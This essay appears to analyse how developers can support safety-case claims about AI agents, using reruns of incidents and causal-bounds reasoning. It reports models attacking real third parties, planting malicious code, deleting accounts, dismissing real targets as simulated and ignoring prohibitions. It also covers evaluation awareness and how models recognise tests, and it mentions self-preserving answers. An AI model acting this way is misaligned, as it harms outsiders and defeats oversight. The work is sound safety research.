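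Anthropic also tried taking context away. It showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fresh copies were asked whether the results were real and the model in the incident wasn't. But even among the results it classified during the incident, it called fewer than 2% real. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something about the long incident run kept it from doing so.

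Anthropic later wrote of its July claim that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now blames the models' biased reasoning, meaning that they interpret evidence to justify continuing, and their recklessness, meaning that they are willing to pursue the task even when this could do harm. Part of the July claim still holds, since a recent, unambiguous message usually stops Mythos 5. That is of little use in a safety case, because a deployed agent will rarely receive such a message at the decisive moment.

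### A second incident and stronger edits

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during testing by the UK's AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise.

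In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted that run just as the model was about to submit the code. When an agent on a long task runs out of room in its context, a summary replaces the history. The researchers edited this summary. In every version, including the control, they corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. For each number of clarifications, they ran 25 continuations of up to 50 turns.

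With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 reruns, which puts the true rate at about 88% or higher with 95% confidence. But when the researchers stopped and asked the model about the same situation, it needed an average of four clarifications to answer, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Testing the claim "it would stop if it knew" by asking the model questions would therefore have given the wrong answer.

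The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. The model continued attacking in 3 of 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% would be far too high for a rule meant to protect strangers.

This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which one plain sentence stopped the model from taking the original route at all. The reason might be that the incidents differ, that Anthropic put its sentence in a fresh tool result rather than a summary, or that AISI gave the model up to 50 turns. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that limits of this kind often come in the instructions rather than in a summary of past work. Their edited summary also contained contradictions, which the model noticed in one of the reruns in which it continued. A model could reasonably be unsure which part to follow when a summary describes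 an attack in progress and also forbids it, though that uncertainty would still have been a good reason to stop.

### The internal research model that stopped

The internal research model was the good news in Anthropic's July report. It had stopped on its own once it recognised a real company, and it was the newest of the three models, so Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign, while saying that it needed more tests to be confident. In September Anthropic described what happened when it restarted the model at the very point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions:

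| Version of the record | Reruns in which the model stood down |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.5% |
| Company's details made clearly fictional | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins with a statement that the situation is real | 100% |

In the last three versions, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning, and the model continued as if it had written them.

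The sentence "it stopped because the company was real" could mean that a model will stop whenever it comes across a real company. The unedited reruns refute this, since about 19 in 20 carried on. It could also mean that the model would not have stopped in the incident if the company had been fictional, and the reruns are unusually strong evidence for this. Rates usually can't settle a claim about one past run, but if no run stops when the company is fictional, then a run that stopped with the real company would not have stopped anyway. Pearl and Beckers, who disagree about most claims of this kind, would both accept that. However, a small error in the rate would weaken the conclusion. If the true rate with a fictional company were 1% instead of zero, up to 18% of the runs that stopped (1 ÷ 5.5) might have stopped either way.

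The best support for the July explanation in these experiments is that this model stopped 100% of the time when its reasoning began with the conclusion that the situation was real. The right comparison is with the neutral statement, after which it stopped 14% of the time, rather than with the unedited record, because adding any statement seems to have made stopping more likely. The difference is still very large.

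But a developer can't write the model's conclusions for it in deployment, and on its own the model tended to reach the wrong one. Earlier in the run, it had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model decided 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. In another replay, the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It then never tried to attack those targets, but it always began looking for simulated ones elsewhere, much as Mythos 5 had in 22% of its reruns.

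A 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions could be tolerable or terrible over a long run. Suppose the model goes on for another 200 actions, which makes 20 windows of ten:

- If each window is an independent chance, the probability that the model stops at some point is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%.
- If the windows are fully correlated, so that a run which doesn't stop in the first window never stops, the probability is 5.5%.

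The truth could easily lie between these. If half of all runs had an 11% chance of stopping in each window and the other half never stopped, 5.5% would still stop in the first window, but the probability of stopping within 20 windows would be about 45%. Anthropic says it doesn't know how far the decisions are correlated. Testers could find out by taking reruns that have already gone on for several windows, restarting from the end of each and measuring the stopping rate again. If the rate had dropped well below 5.5%, they should distrust the 68% figure. Even 68% offers little reassurance, because with independent windows the model would take about 180 actions, on average, to stop.

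For a developer, the most useful edit may be one that let the model quit. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the exercise without losing marks if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In reruns from the point where the model learned that its target had gone offline, it always gave up within four turns. In reruns from a later point, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. This supports the claim that the model would have harmed nobody if it had been free to quit, provided that it could have done so early. The option to quit also has to work. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort an impossible exercise. The command didn't work, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

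### What else an edit changes

An edit may fail because the new text doesn't fit the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from another context changed the rate of blackmail only slightly and unpredictably, and models often ignored them or soon overrode them. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model generate alternatives at that point and kept one with the intended meaning. In some cases, this eliminated blackmail.

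A reviewer should therefore be wary of a claim in a safety case that inserting a warning made no difference. This objection is weaker against the finding that realistic evidence didn't stop Mythos 5. Those edits changed tool results, which the model doesn't write, and the jump from 11% to 88% shows that the model registered the changes.

Edits can also change more than the tester intends. For example, a neutral statement raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, an effect nobody would have seen without that control. The offer of a way out combined a new command, permission to use it and a promise of no penalty, so we can't tell from the reruns which of them mattered. A developer who adds only the command to a product is using a different condition from the one Anthropic tested.

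Harmful steps from before the restart stay in the record, and a model may continue them partly because they are there. Anthropic acknowledges that this may account for some of the misbehaviour in its reruns. In separate tests, UK AISI started models partway through acts of sabotage to see whether they would continue. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. Earlier harmful steps evidently don't make every model continue, although those scenarios were different, and Mythos 5 may be more prone to this than others.

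The history matters even more when it belongs to another model. Anthropic put newer models into the old records and looked at their next turn. Claude Opus 5 never went ahead from action 67 of the Mythos 5 record, but it almost always did from a similar decision in the internal research model's record. A developer could quote either number in a safety case for Opus 5, but neither measures how often Opus 5 would get itself into such a position. Models also differ in which edits they respond to. Further evidence that the target was real did not change what Opus 4.7 did, but it mostly backed off when the record made clear that it had no authorisation.

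Both investigations used models to simulate the tools and to grade the results. Simulated tool replies are a particular problem here, because a model that notices something false in them has good reason to think it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. Grading errors are less of a worry when testing whether a change made a difference than when quoting the rate itself in a safety case, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so under both conditions.

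Even a perfect set of reruns shows only what the model does from the restart point. If one session in 100,000 reaches a point like action 67 and the model goes ahead in 45% of those, then about one session in 220,000 ends badly. The reruns provide the 45%, but the developer needs another source for how often sessions reach that point, because more reruns from the same few moments won't measure it.

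Anthropic tested its own models, and Järviniemi and colleagues investigated an incident in their own institute's evaluations, comparing notes with Anthropic during the work. METR is to provide outside scrutiny. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks, and AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate and relied only on the risk report. A reviewer who finds any of these rates in a safety case should ask whether METR's investigation of the incidents supports them.

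## When the condition is something the model must believe

Many safety cases rely on the claim that a model "would behave the same if it thought the situation was real". The main obstacle to supporting this claim is evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

A tester can put a logging notice in the context and be sure it is there, but cannot do the same with a belief, which here means whatever inside the model makes it act as if something were so. The tester can only write a prompt or build an environment and hope that the model draws the intended conclusion. Even when behaviour changes, the belief may not be the reason. Suppose the prompt says that real customers depend on a database, and the agent stops deleting records. It may have concluded that the customers were real, or it may have read the sentence as a request to be careful, in which case it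 would have been just as careful in an exercise.

By Woodward's standard, the sentence is an intervention on the belief only if it affects behaviour through the belief alone. The tester can check this with a control sentence, such as "treat the customers in this exercise as you would real ones". If the control has the same effect on behaviour, the tester can't attribute that effect to the belief.

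Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that a cue revealing a safety test may also lead a model to misbehave in an attempt to give the researchers an interesting result. Such a model would look worse in tests than in use, whereas a scheming model would look better in tests.

"Real" can also mean several things. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and still took it for part of the exercise. OpenAI found a model whose reasoning referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it was unclear which one the model believed it was in. A claim should therefore specify whether the model must believe that its actions have real consequences, that nobody is grading it, or both.

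### Telling the model that it is deployed

The easiest way to make a model believe it is serving real users is to say so in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Baek and colleagues tested whether models believe this. They had GPT-5 write pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher and one in the style of an ordinary user, and asked several models whether they were in an evaluation or in deployment. Even when the system prompt said they were deployed, the probability of the answer "evaluation" was between 15% and 55%. The researcher's style raised it by 13 to 27 percentage points. In a separate comparison, models that reason before they answer said "evaluation" 9 to 31 points more often than versions that don't.

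These figures come from asking models whether they were being evaluated, and the question itself suggests a test. A model that never considered this while working might still answer "evaluation" when asked. The 15–55% therefore doesn't measure how many ordinary runs are affected, but it does show that a tester can't assume a model told "you are deployed" will believe it.

The wording matters too. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of the model Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They did this with about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models that behave this way, followed by further training on edited examples. The sign then shows, prompt by prompt, what the model made of its situation.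 The table gives the percentage of answers that contained it:

| Prompts | No statement | Told it is deployed | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| Questions that invite common errors (TruthfulQA) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

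Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the word "deployment" has little effect because someone can evaluate a deployed model. The last column could show almost perfect control over the model's belief, or it could show the model following an instruction. The model had learned a rule about evaluations, so it may have read "this is not an evaluation" as an instruction to leave out the sign, regardless of what it believed about the exam question.

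### Making the test look real

Testers can also remove the cues that reveal a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

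*EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge material from 13 benchmarks, and they distinguished tests from deployment with an AUROC above 0.75. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a judge gives a random test a higher score for looking like a test than it gives a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Rewording a test helps if the model recognises it by its format. In the preliminary experiment *rephrasing reduces eval awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally failed to recognise mathematics questions as tests after the experimenter reworded them. But Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that larger models often infer from context that they are being tested, so rewording may help less with them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized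 Eval Awareness* reports that in scenarios which tempt an agent to misbehave, recognition depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. A test with convincing email headers could therefore still fail if nobody would give an agent that task.

Agents also need believable replies from their tools. Williams and colleagues had a model invent these replies for simulated coding sessions based on about 120,000 real ones from OpenAI's staff. They showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still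 notice something that GPT-5.4 missed.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most of these problems by using real conversations. They take a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Because the messages come from a real user, the tester doesn't have to imitate one. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.

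GPT-5.2 classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that, so at most about 14%. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of runs in conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations, and the replays were again close to real use. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here, but in an actual forecast the new model has to continue from another model's replies, which might let it recognize the replay.

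Replay also makes predictions that people can check after release. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better on average than assuming no change since the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the replay software and the live system.

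For ordinary use, this is probably the best way to meet the condition, because the model is in much the same position as it will be after release. It is less helpful for the claims that matter most in a safety case. Replay covers only situations that users have already put a model in. These experiments also regenerated only a single reply, while serious sabotage might take hundreds of steps. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that doesn't help with an opportunity that no past conversation contains.

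### What the model says about its situation

Many models write out their reasoning, so testers can count how often it mentions a test. This gives only a lower bound on how often the model recognises one. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned unprompted that it was in a test | 11.0% | 2.3% |
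| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A developer who looked only at unprompted remarks would have thought the problem had shrunk by four-fifths. Unprompted remarks may become a worse measure as models gain control over what they write. Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of their reasoning, according to its *System Card* (2026).

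Asking a model directly finds more, but the answer depends on how the tester asks. When Anthropic paused the record of the Mythos 5 incident and asked about harm to real systems, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. When Anthropic told the model that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read, the rate was 27%.

Anthropic also put the safety-case claim to its internal research model almost word for word, asking whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it was doing. A model's answer to "what would you do if this were real?" is therefore poor evidence of what it would do.

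Testers can edit the reasoning instead, as Anthropic did when it wrote the opening words for this model. Such edits affect some models more than others. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another experiment they cite, on openly available reasoning models, similar edits had little or no effect on the answers. A model may also still recognize that it is being tested after the remark is removed.

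### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe could in principle detect a belief the model never states.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six openly available models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts across the pairs to get a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. They then tested the probes on 100 real conversations from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and repeated this ten times with fresh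 samples.

Models process text in a series of layers, and a probe can read any of them. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models, which is better than chance but not good enough to classify single runs. If the scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off at an AUROC of 0.7 misclassifies about 36% of prompts. At other layers, some probes did worse than guessing, so a tester has to choose the layer before looking at the results that will go into the safety case.

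It's also unclear what the probes detect. WildChat and MASK prompts differ in topic and style, and a probe could separate them on that basis without detecting any belief about being tested. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) adds that the signal could reflect familiarity with benchmark data. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe scores with what the models wrote and found almost no relationship. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with a random direction.

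Donnelly and colleagues could check probes against a better standard, because their model's § shows when it has recognised an evaluation. They tested ten probes and two other ways of reading activations, all built on the original model, on four sets of prompts. The best version of each method had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72, and on one of the four sets none clearly beat guessing. However, the § is a limited standard, because it mostly follows exam-like formats and rarely appeared in agent tasks, even when the prompt said the model was under evaluation. A probe that disagrees with it therefore isn't necessarily wrong about evaluation awareness in general.

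Anthropic examined 234 steps at which Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated, using a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. At 44 of those steps (19%), the description suggested that the situation was real. Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up and treats this as weak evidence.

### Steering the activations

If a direction in the activations represents "this is a test", testers can shift the activations along it while the model runs. This is called steering, and it comes closer than any prompt to setting the belief itself.

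In the clearest demonstration, the researchers already knew how their model responded to tests. Donnelly and colleagues report that Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, a kind of label, to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering it towards deployment reduced the hints. In their own model, Donnelly and colleagues found that steering towards deployment had a larger but uneven effect compared with using the word "deployment". The sign fell from 14.8% to 0.9% of answers on WildChat, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on the general-knowledge exam. Combining methods may work better. Singh and Chaudhary combined steering with a cleaned-up prompt on 200 prompts that small models strongly associated with tests, and changed the behaviour in about 71% of cases, more than either method did alone.

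These results concern signs, labels and other harmless behaviour, while a safety case needs to know whether harmful behaviour increases when the model stops suspecting a test. There is less evidence on that, and it is mixed:

- Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "evaluation" and got more remarks about being tested, but did not measure harmful behaviour. Steering the other way could show little, since the models hardly mentioned tests to begin with.
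- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B away from test awareness, and its rate of self-preserving answers hardly changed. Steering towards awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%.
- According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, steering against awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

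Words that indicate awareness of being tested appeared in only 0.8% of Nemotron's unsteered answers. If the model rarely suspected a test, steering had little suspicion to remove, and the result is less reassuring than it looks.

Steering can also change behaviour in other ways. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the steering direction into a part for recognising the situation and a part for choosing an action. Steering along the second part could change what the model does without changing its belief. Strong steering can also damage a model, as when Qwen3-32B returned empty answers in some of Heidari and colleagues' runs. A tester should therefore also steer by the same amount in random directions for comparison. *Steering Awareness* (2025) shows that researchers can train models to notice steering and even name the concept involved. A model that could do this without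 such training might take the steering as a sign of a test.

### A simulation that the model recognised

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. A second model, acting as auditor, created the surroundings and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like plant a malicious package, deceive a person or break into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

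In every harmful run, the model called something in the situation fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people or systems it met were bots or actors. A developer might be tempted to conclude that these models do no severe harm when they believe everything is real.

The runs can't support that conclusion, because nobody controlled what the model believed. A model may call the situation fake to justify a step it is already inclined to take to finish its task, and Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 did this. In that case, the plan would have shaped the stated belief, which would explain the perfect match between harm and claims of fakery. The relevant sample is also small, because Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 123 of its 150 runs, which leaves at most 27 in which it took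 everything to be real. Even if it did so in all 27, the absence of severe harm in them is compatible with a true rate of severe harm of up to about 10%.

The model was also right that it was in a simulation, and the human messages read as if a language model had written them because one had. A model that attacks only what it correctly recognises as fake may be safe in use, but one that calls anything fake when this suits its task is dangerous. Both would attack in this simulation and say the target was fake, so we can't tell from the 82% which kind of model Mythos 5 is. The original incident is some evidence that it is the dangerous kind, because there it said the same about real systems. Anthropic adds that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

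A claim about what the model does when it believes the situation is real covers only part of the risk in deployment. For example, with invented numbers, if a model recognizes a real situation as real 90% of the time, it might do harm in 0.1% of those cases. In the other 10%, it thinks the situation is fake and might do harm in 30% of cases. The overall rate would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, nearly all of it from cases the claim doesn't cover. Anthropic reports progress on both factors behind this remaining risk. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to take severe actions when they did.

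### What a tester has to show

A reasonable standard is that the model suspects a test no more often during testing than during real use of the same kind. Requiring that it never suspect a test would be too strict, since GPT-5.2 classed 5.38% of genuine conversations as tests. Testers should measure suspicion in the runs that the safety case relies on, and by more than one method, because written reasoning leaves things out and a direct question can prompt the answer. If the model's view varies from run to run, only the runs in which it believed the situation was real bear directly on the claim. Even those runs may be unusual, for instance because their tasks were easier.

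The claim that a model "would behave the same" predicts no difference in behaviour, but a failed attempt to change the model's belief will also produce no difference. The tester therefore has to show that the belief changed before citing unchanged behaviour as evidence. If the behaviour did change, the tester needs controls, such as a sentence that asks for care without saying that anyone is real, to check for other causes. Similar rates from several quite different methods, such as replay and steering, would be stronger evidence still, because the methods are unlikely to share the same side effect.

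A developer who can't show that the model believed a test was real can still report what the model did in it. If the model completed a dangerous task in an obvious test, it can do that task. If it caused harm while calling the situation fake, the developer can't dismiss the result without evidence that the model reliably tells real situations from fake ones. If it behaved well, the developer can claim only that it behaved well in a test it recognised.

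Anthropic has sometimes gone further and withheld results. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, it declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder, because the model often said it was in a test and probably recognised other tests without saying so. Anthropic was right not to present those results as a forecast, but a reviewer would learn more if it published them with the rate at which the model recognised the tests. A safety case could say, for example, "The model sabotaged nothing in 500 staged runs. It identified 40% of them as tests when asked, and we do not know what it would do if it believed such an opportunity was real."

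## Putting limits on what cannot be tested directly

Even if testers do everything well, so that the agent takes the test for real work and they run it many times, they can't give an exact probability for what one past run would have done under other conditions, because each run happens under only one set of conditions. They also can't vouch for kinds of use they never tried. But the results do rule out some answers. Economists call this partial identification, an approach they associate with Charles Manski. The analyst first reports every value that fits the data, then shows how far each extra assumption narrows the range.

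The deployment logs from earlier are a simple example. Of 1,000 sessions, 500 carried the logging notice, and 25 of those ended in tampering. If we assume nothing about the other 500, the number that would have ended in tampering had all 1,000 carried the notice could be anything from 25 to 525, or 2.5% to 52.5%. The width of this range equals the share of sessions that lacked the notice, so a million more logs in the same proportions would not narrow it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) has a section on "Manski-type" limits of this sort. An experiment can reduce this range to a single value, but there are other ranges that no experiment can reduce to one.

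### Would the change have prevented the harm?

Suppose an agent did harm under condition x, and a developer claims that it would have refrained under condition x′. Pearl calls the probability that this claim is true the probability of necessity, because the claim implies that x was necessary for the harm. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Tian and Pearl worked out how tightly data can bound this probability.

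Suppose an experimenter decides which runs get which condition, and finds harm in a share p of runs under x and a share q under x′. As before, every run is one of four kinds. Let a be the share of runs in which the change from x to x′ prevents harm:

| Kind of run | Under x | Under x′ | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change prevents harm | Harm | No harm | a |
| Harm either way | Harm | Harm | p − a |
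| The change causes harm | No harm | Harm | q − (p − a) |
| No harm either way | No harm | No harm | 1 − q − a |

The limits follow in three steps:

1. The experiment gives p and q but not a. The top two rows must add up to p, the middle two to q, and all four to 1, which gives the expressions in the last column.
2. No share can be negative. So a is at least 0 and at least p − q, and it is at most p and at most 1 − q.
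3. We know that the run in question did harm under x, so it belongs to one of the top two rows, which contain a share p of all runs. The probability that the change would have prevented the harm is therefore a ÷ p.

This probability is at least max(0, (p − q)/p) and at most min(1, (1 − q)/p). For the logging notice, p = 6% and q = 3.5%, which gives the 42–100% range mentioned earlier. Tian and Pearl show that nobody can tighten these limits without adding assumptions or other data.

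The upper limit drops below 100% only if p and q add up to more than 1, so for rare harms, this kind of experiment can never show that a safeguard would probably have made no difference.

The probability of causation can be higher than its lower limit, so the limit isn't a best guess. Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a disease if it more than doubles the risk, because the lower limit is then above 50%. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, point out that a smaller increase in risk doesn't show that the probability is below 50%. Leaving out the notice multiplies the risk of tampering by only 1.7, but the notice might still have prevented all the incidents.

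### The Opus 4.7 reruns

In one of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it came across a real company with nearly the same name, broke in, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic restarted the model from the record of this incident with three different edits. One added a domain registration record showing that the business had existed for years. Another added a banner to the company's own system saying that access was not permitted. The third put a more forceful note prohibiting access in the user's turn.

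Anthropic divided the runs into those that only read pages or data and those that also wrote data, scanned the system or tried to bypass a login. The last column applies the formula above to Anthropic's rates and is not Anthropic's own.

| Version of the record | Read only | Wrote, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company | Probability that the edit would have prevented any action |
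|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% | |
| Domain record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 3–48% |
| Banner | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% | 67–100% |
| User's note | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For the banner, the lower limit is (68.7 − 22.9) ÷ 68.7, or 67%. For the domain record, the lower limit is (68.7 − 66.7) ÷ 68.7, or 3%, and the upper limit is (100 − 66.7) ÷ 68.7, or 48%. This upper limit is informative because the model acted in most runs of both versions. A developer could write that the banner would probably have kept Opus 4.7 away from the company, and that the domain record probably wouldn't have.

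The answer depends on what counts as harm. If only the more serious actions count, p is 20.8%, and the range becomes 90–100% for the banner and 20–100% for the domain record, which is too wide to be of much use. Anthropic found the same momentum effect in this incident as in the Mythos 5 one, so the banner might have had less effect if the model had read it many actions earlier.

These ranges treat the measured rates as exact. Anthropic doesn't say how many reruns it made, but all the percentages match multiples of 1/48 after rounding, so it probably ran each version 48 times or some multiple of that. With 48 runs, allowing for 95% margins of error widens the banner's range from 67–100% to about 42–100%, and the domain record's from 3–48% to about 0–76%. The note's 100% becomes about 90–100%, because a true rate of 6% could easily produce no actions in 48 runs. The claim that the banner would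 probably have prevented the action is therefore likely but not quite established, since the range extends below 50%. With 96 reruns of each version and the same rates, the lower end would be 51%.

Beckers would give single figures, because he takes the probability of the counterfactual to be the ordinary rate under the other condition. His figures would be 77% for the banner and 33% for the domain record. Both fall within the ranges, as they must if his view is one of the possibilities the data allow.

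### Assuming that the change never causes harm

Monotonicity, the assumption that the change never causes harm, sets the third row of the table of four kinds to zero. Then a equals p − q, and the probability that the change would have prevented the harm is exactly (p − q)/p, the lower limit. Under this assumption, the probability of preventing the intrusion is 67% for the banner and 3% for the domain record.

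Assuming monotonicity doesn't help a developer show that a new safeguard would have worked, because the lower limit holds without it. But it lets someone who wants to deny that a missing domain record mattered replace "up to 48%" with "3%". A reviewer who sees a single figure for such a claim should check whether the writer has assumed monotonicity without saying so.

As noted earlier, experiments can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. Dawid and colleagues call it "strong, perhaps overstrong".

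The defence has to rest on how the change works. A monitor that ends the session at the first suspicious command can hardly cause harm later in that session. If the monitor instead blocks the command and lets the agent continue, the agent may find a more damaging route. A banner is harder to defend than either monitor. In a hacking exercise, a message denying access might suggest to the model that it has found the right target. Any new text also changes the probabilities of everything the model writes afterwards. If the outcomes with and without the banner were independent, as on Beckers's account, the model would act with the banner but not without it in about 7% of runs (31.3% × 22.9%).

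### What other evidence can narrow the range

Tian and Pearl show that an experiment combined with records of what people chose for themselves can give tighter limits than either alone. In their invented example, a man died after taking a drug, and a court wants to know the probability that he would have lived without it. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the trial alone shows only that this probability is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 deaths among those who avoided the drug account for all of these, so the two people who took it and died would have lived without it, and the probability is 100%.

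Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the result is also extremely sensitive to small changes in them. If 15 people in the trial had died without the drug instead of 14, the same reasoning would predict 30 deaths among the 2,000, and the range would become 0–100%. Reviewers should redo such a calculation with a few more or fewer cases. For the logging notice, adding the deployment logs to the experiment raises the lower limit only from 42% to 44%.

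Another way to narrow the range is to divide the cases into groups, which Kuroki (2012) also proposed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which treatment raises the recovery rate from 12% to 60% in half the population and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the other half. Overall, treatment raises the rate from 18% to 36%, so the probability that it cured a given patient who took it and recovered is 50–100%. If we know the patient belongs to the first half, the range is 80–100%. Even if we don't know which half the patient belongs to, the group results raise the lower limit to 67%, because at least 24 of every 100 treated people must owe their recovery to the treatment and only 36 recover.

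Grouping doesn't help when a tester restarts an agent from the exact point of an incident, because all the reruns share the same task and history. Information about what happens after that point can still help by lowering the upper limit. In another example from Dawid and colleagues, the treatment works entirely through one observable intermediate step, which narrows the range from 60–100% to 60–76%. A developer might try this with the model's written reasoning, for example by recording whether it mentions permission. But the narrower range requires that the banner affect the model's actions only through that remark, and models don't write down everything that influences them. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes a way to use whatever parts of the causal structure an analyst knows, without having to defend a complete diagram.

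### No failures in 150 runs

The relevant number for forecasting an agent's next session is 22.9%, the rate with the banner in place. None of the ranges above is a forecast. Tian and Pearl would use them to guide later decisions only if the background factors stay constant in the meantime, and they don't here, because the next session has new random draws.

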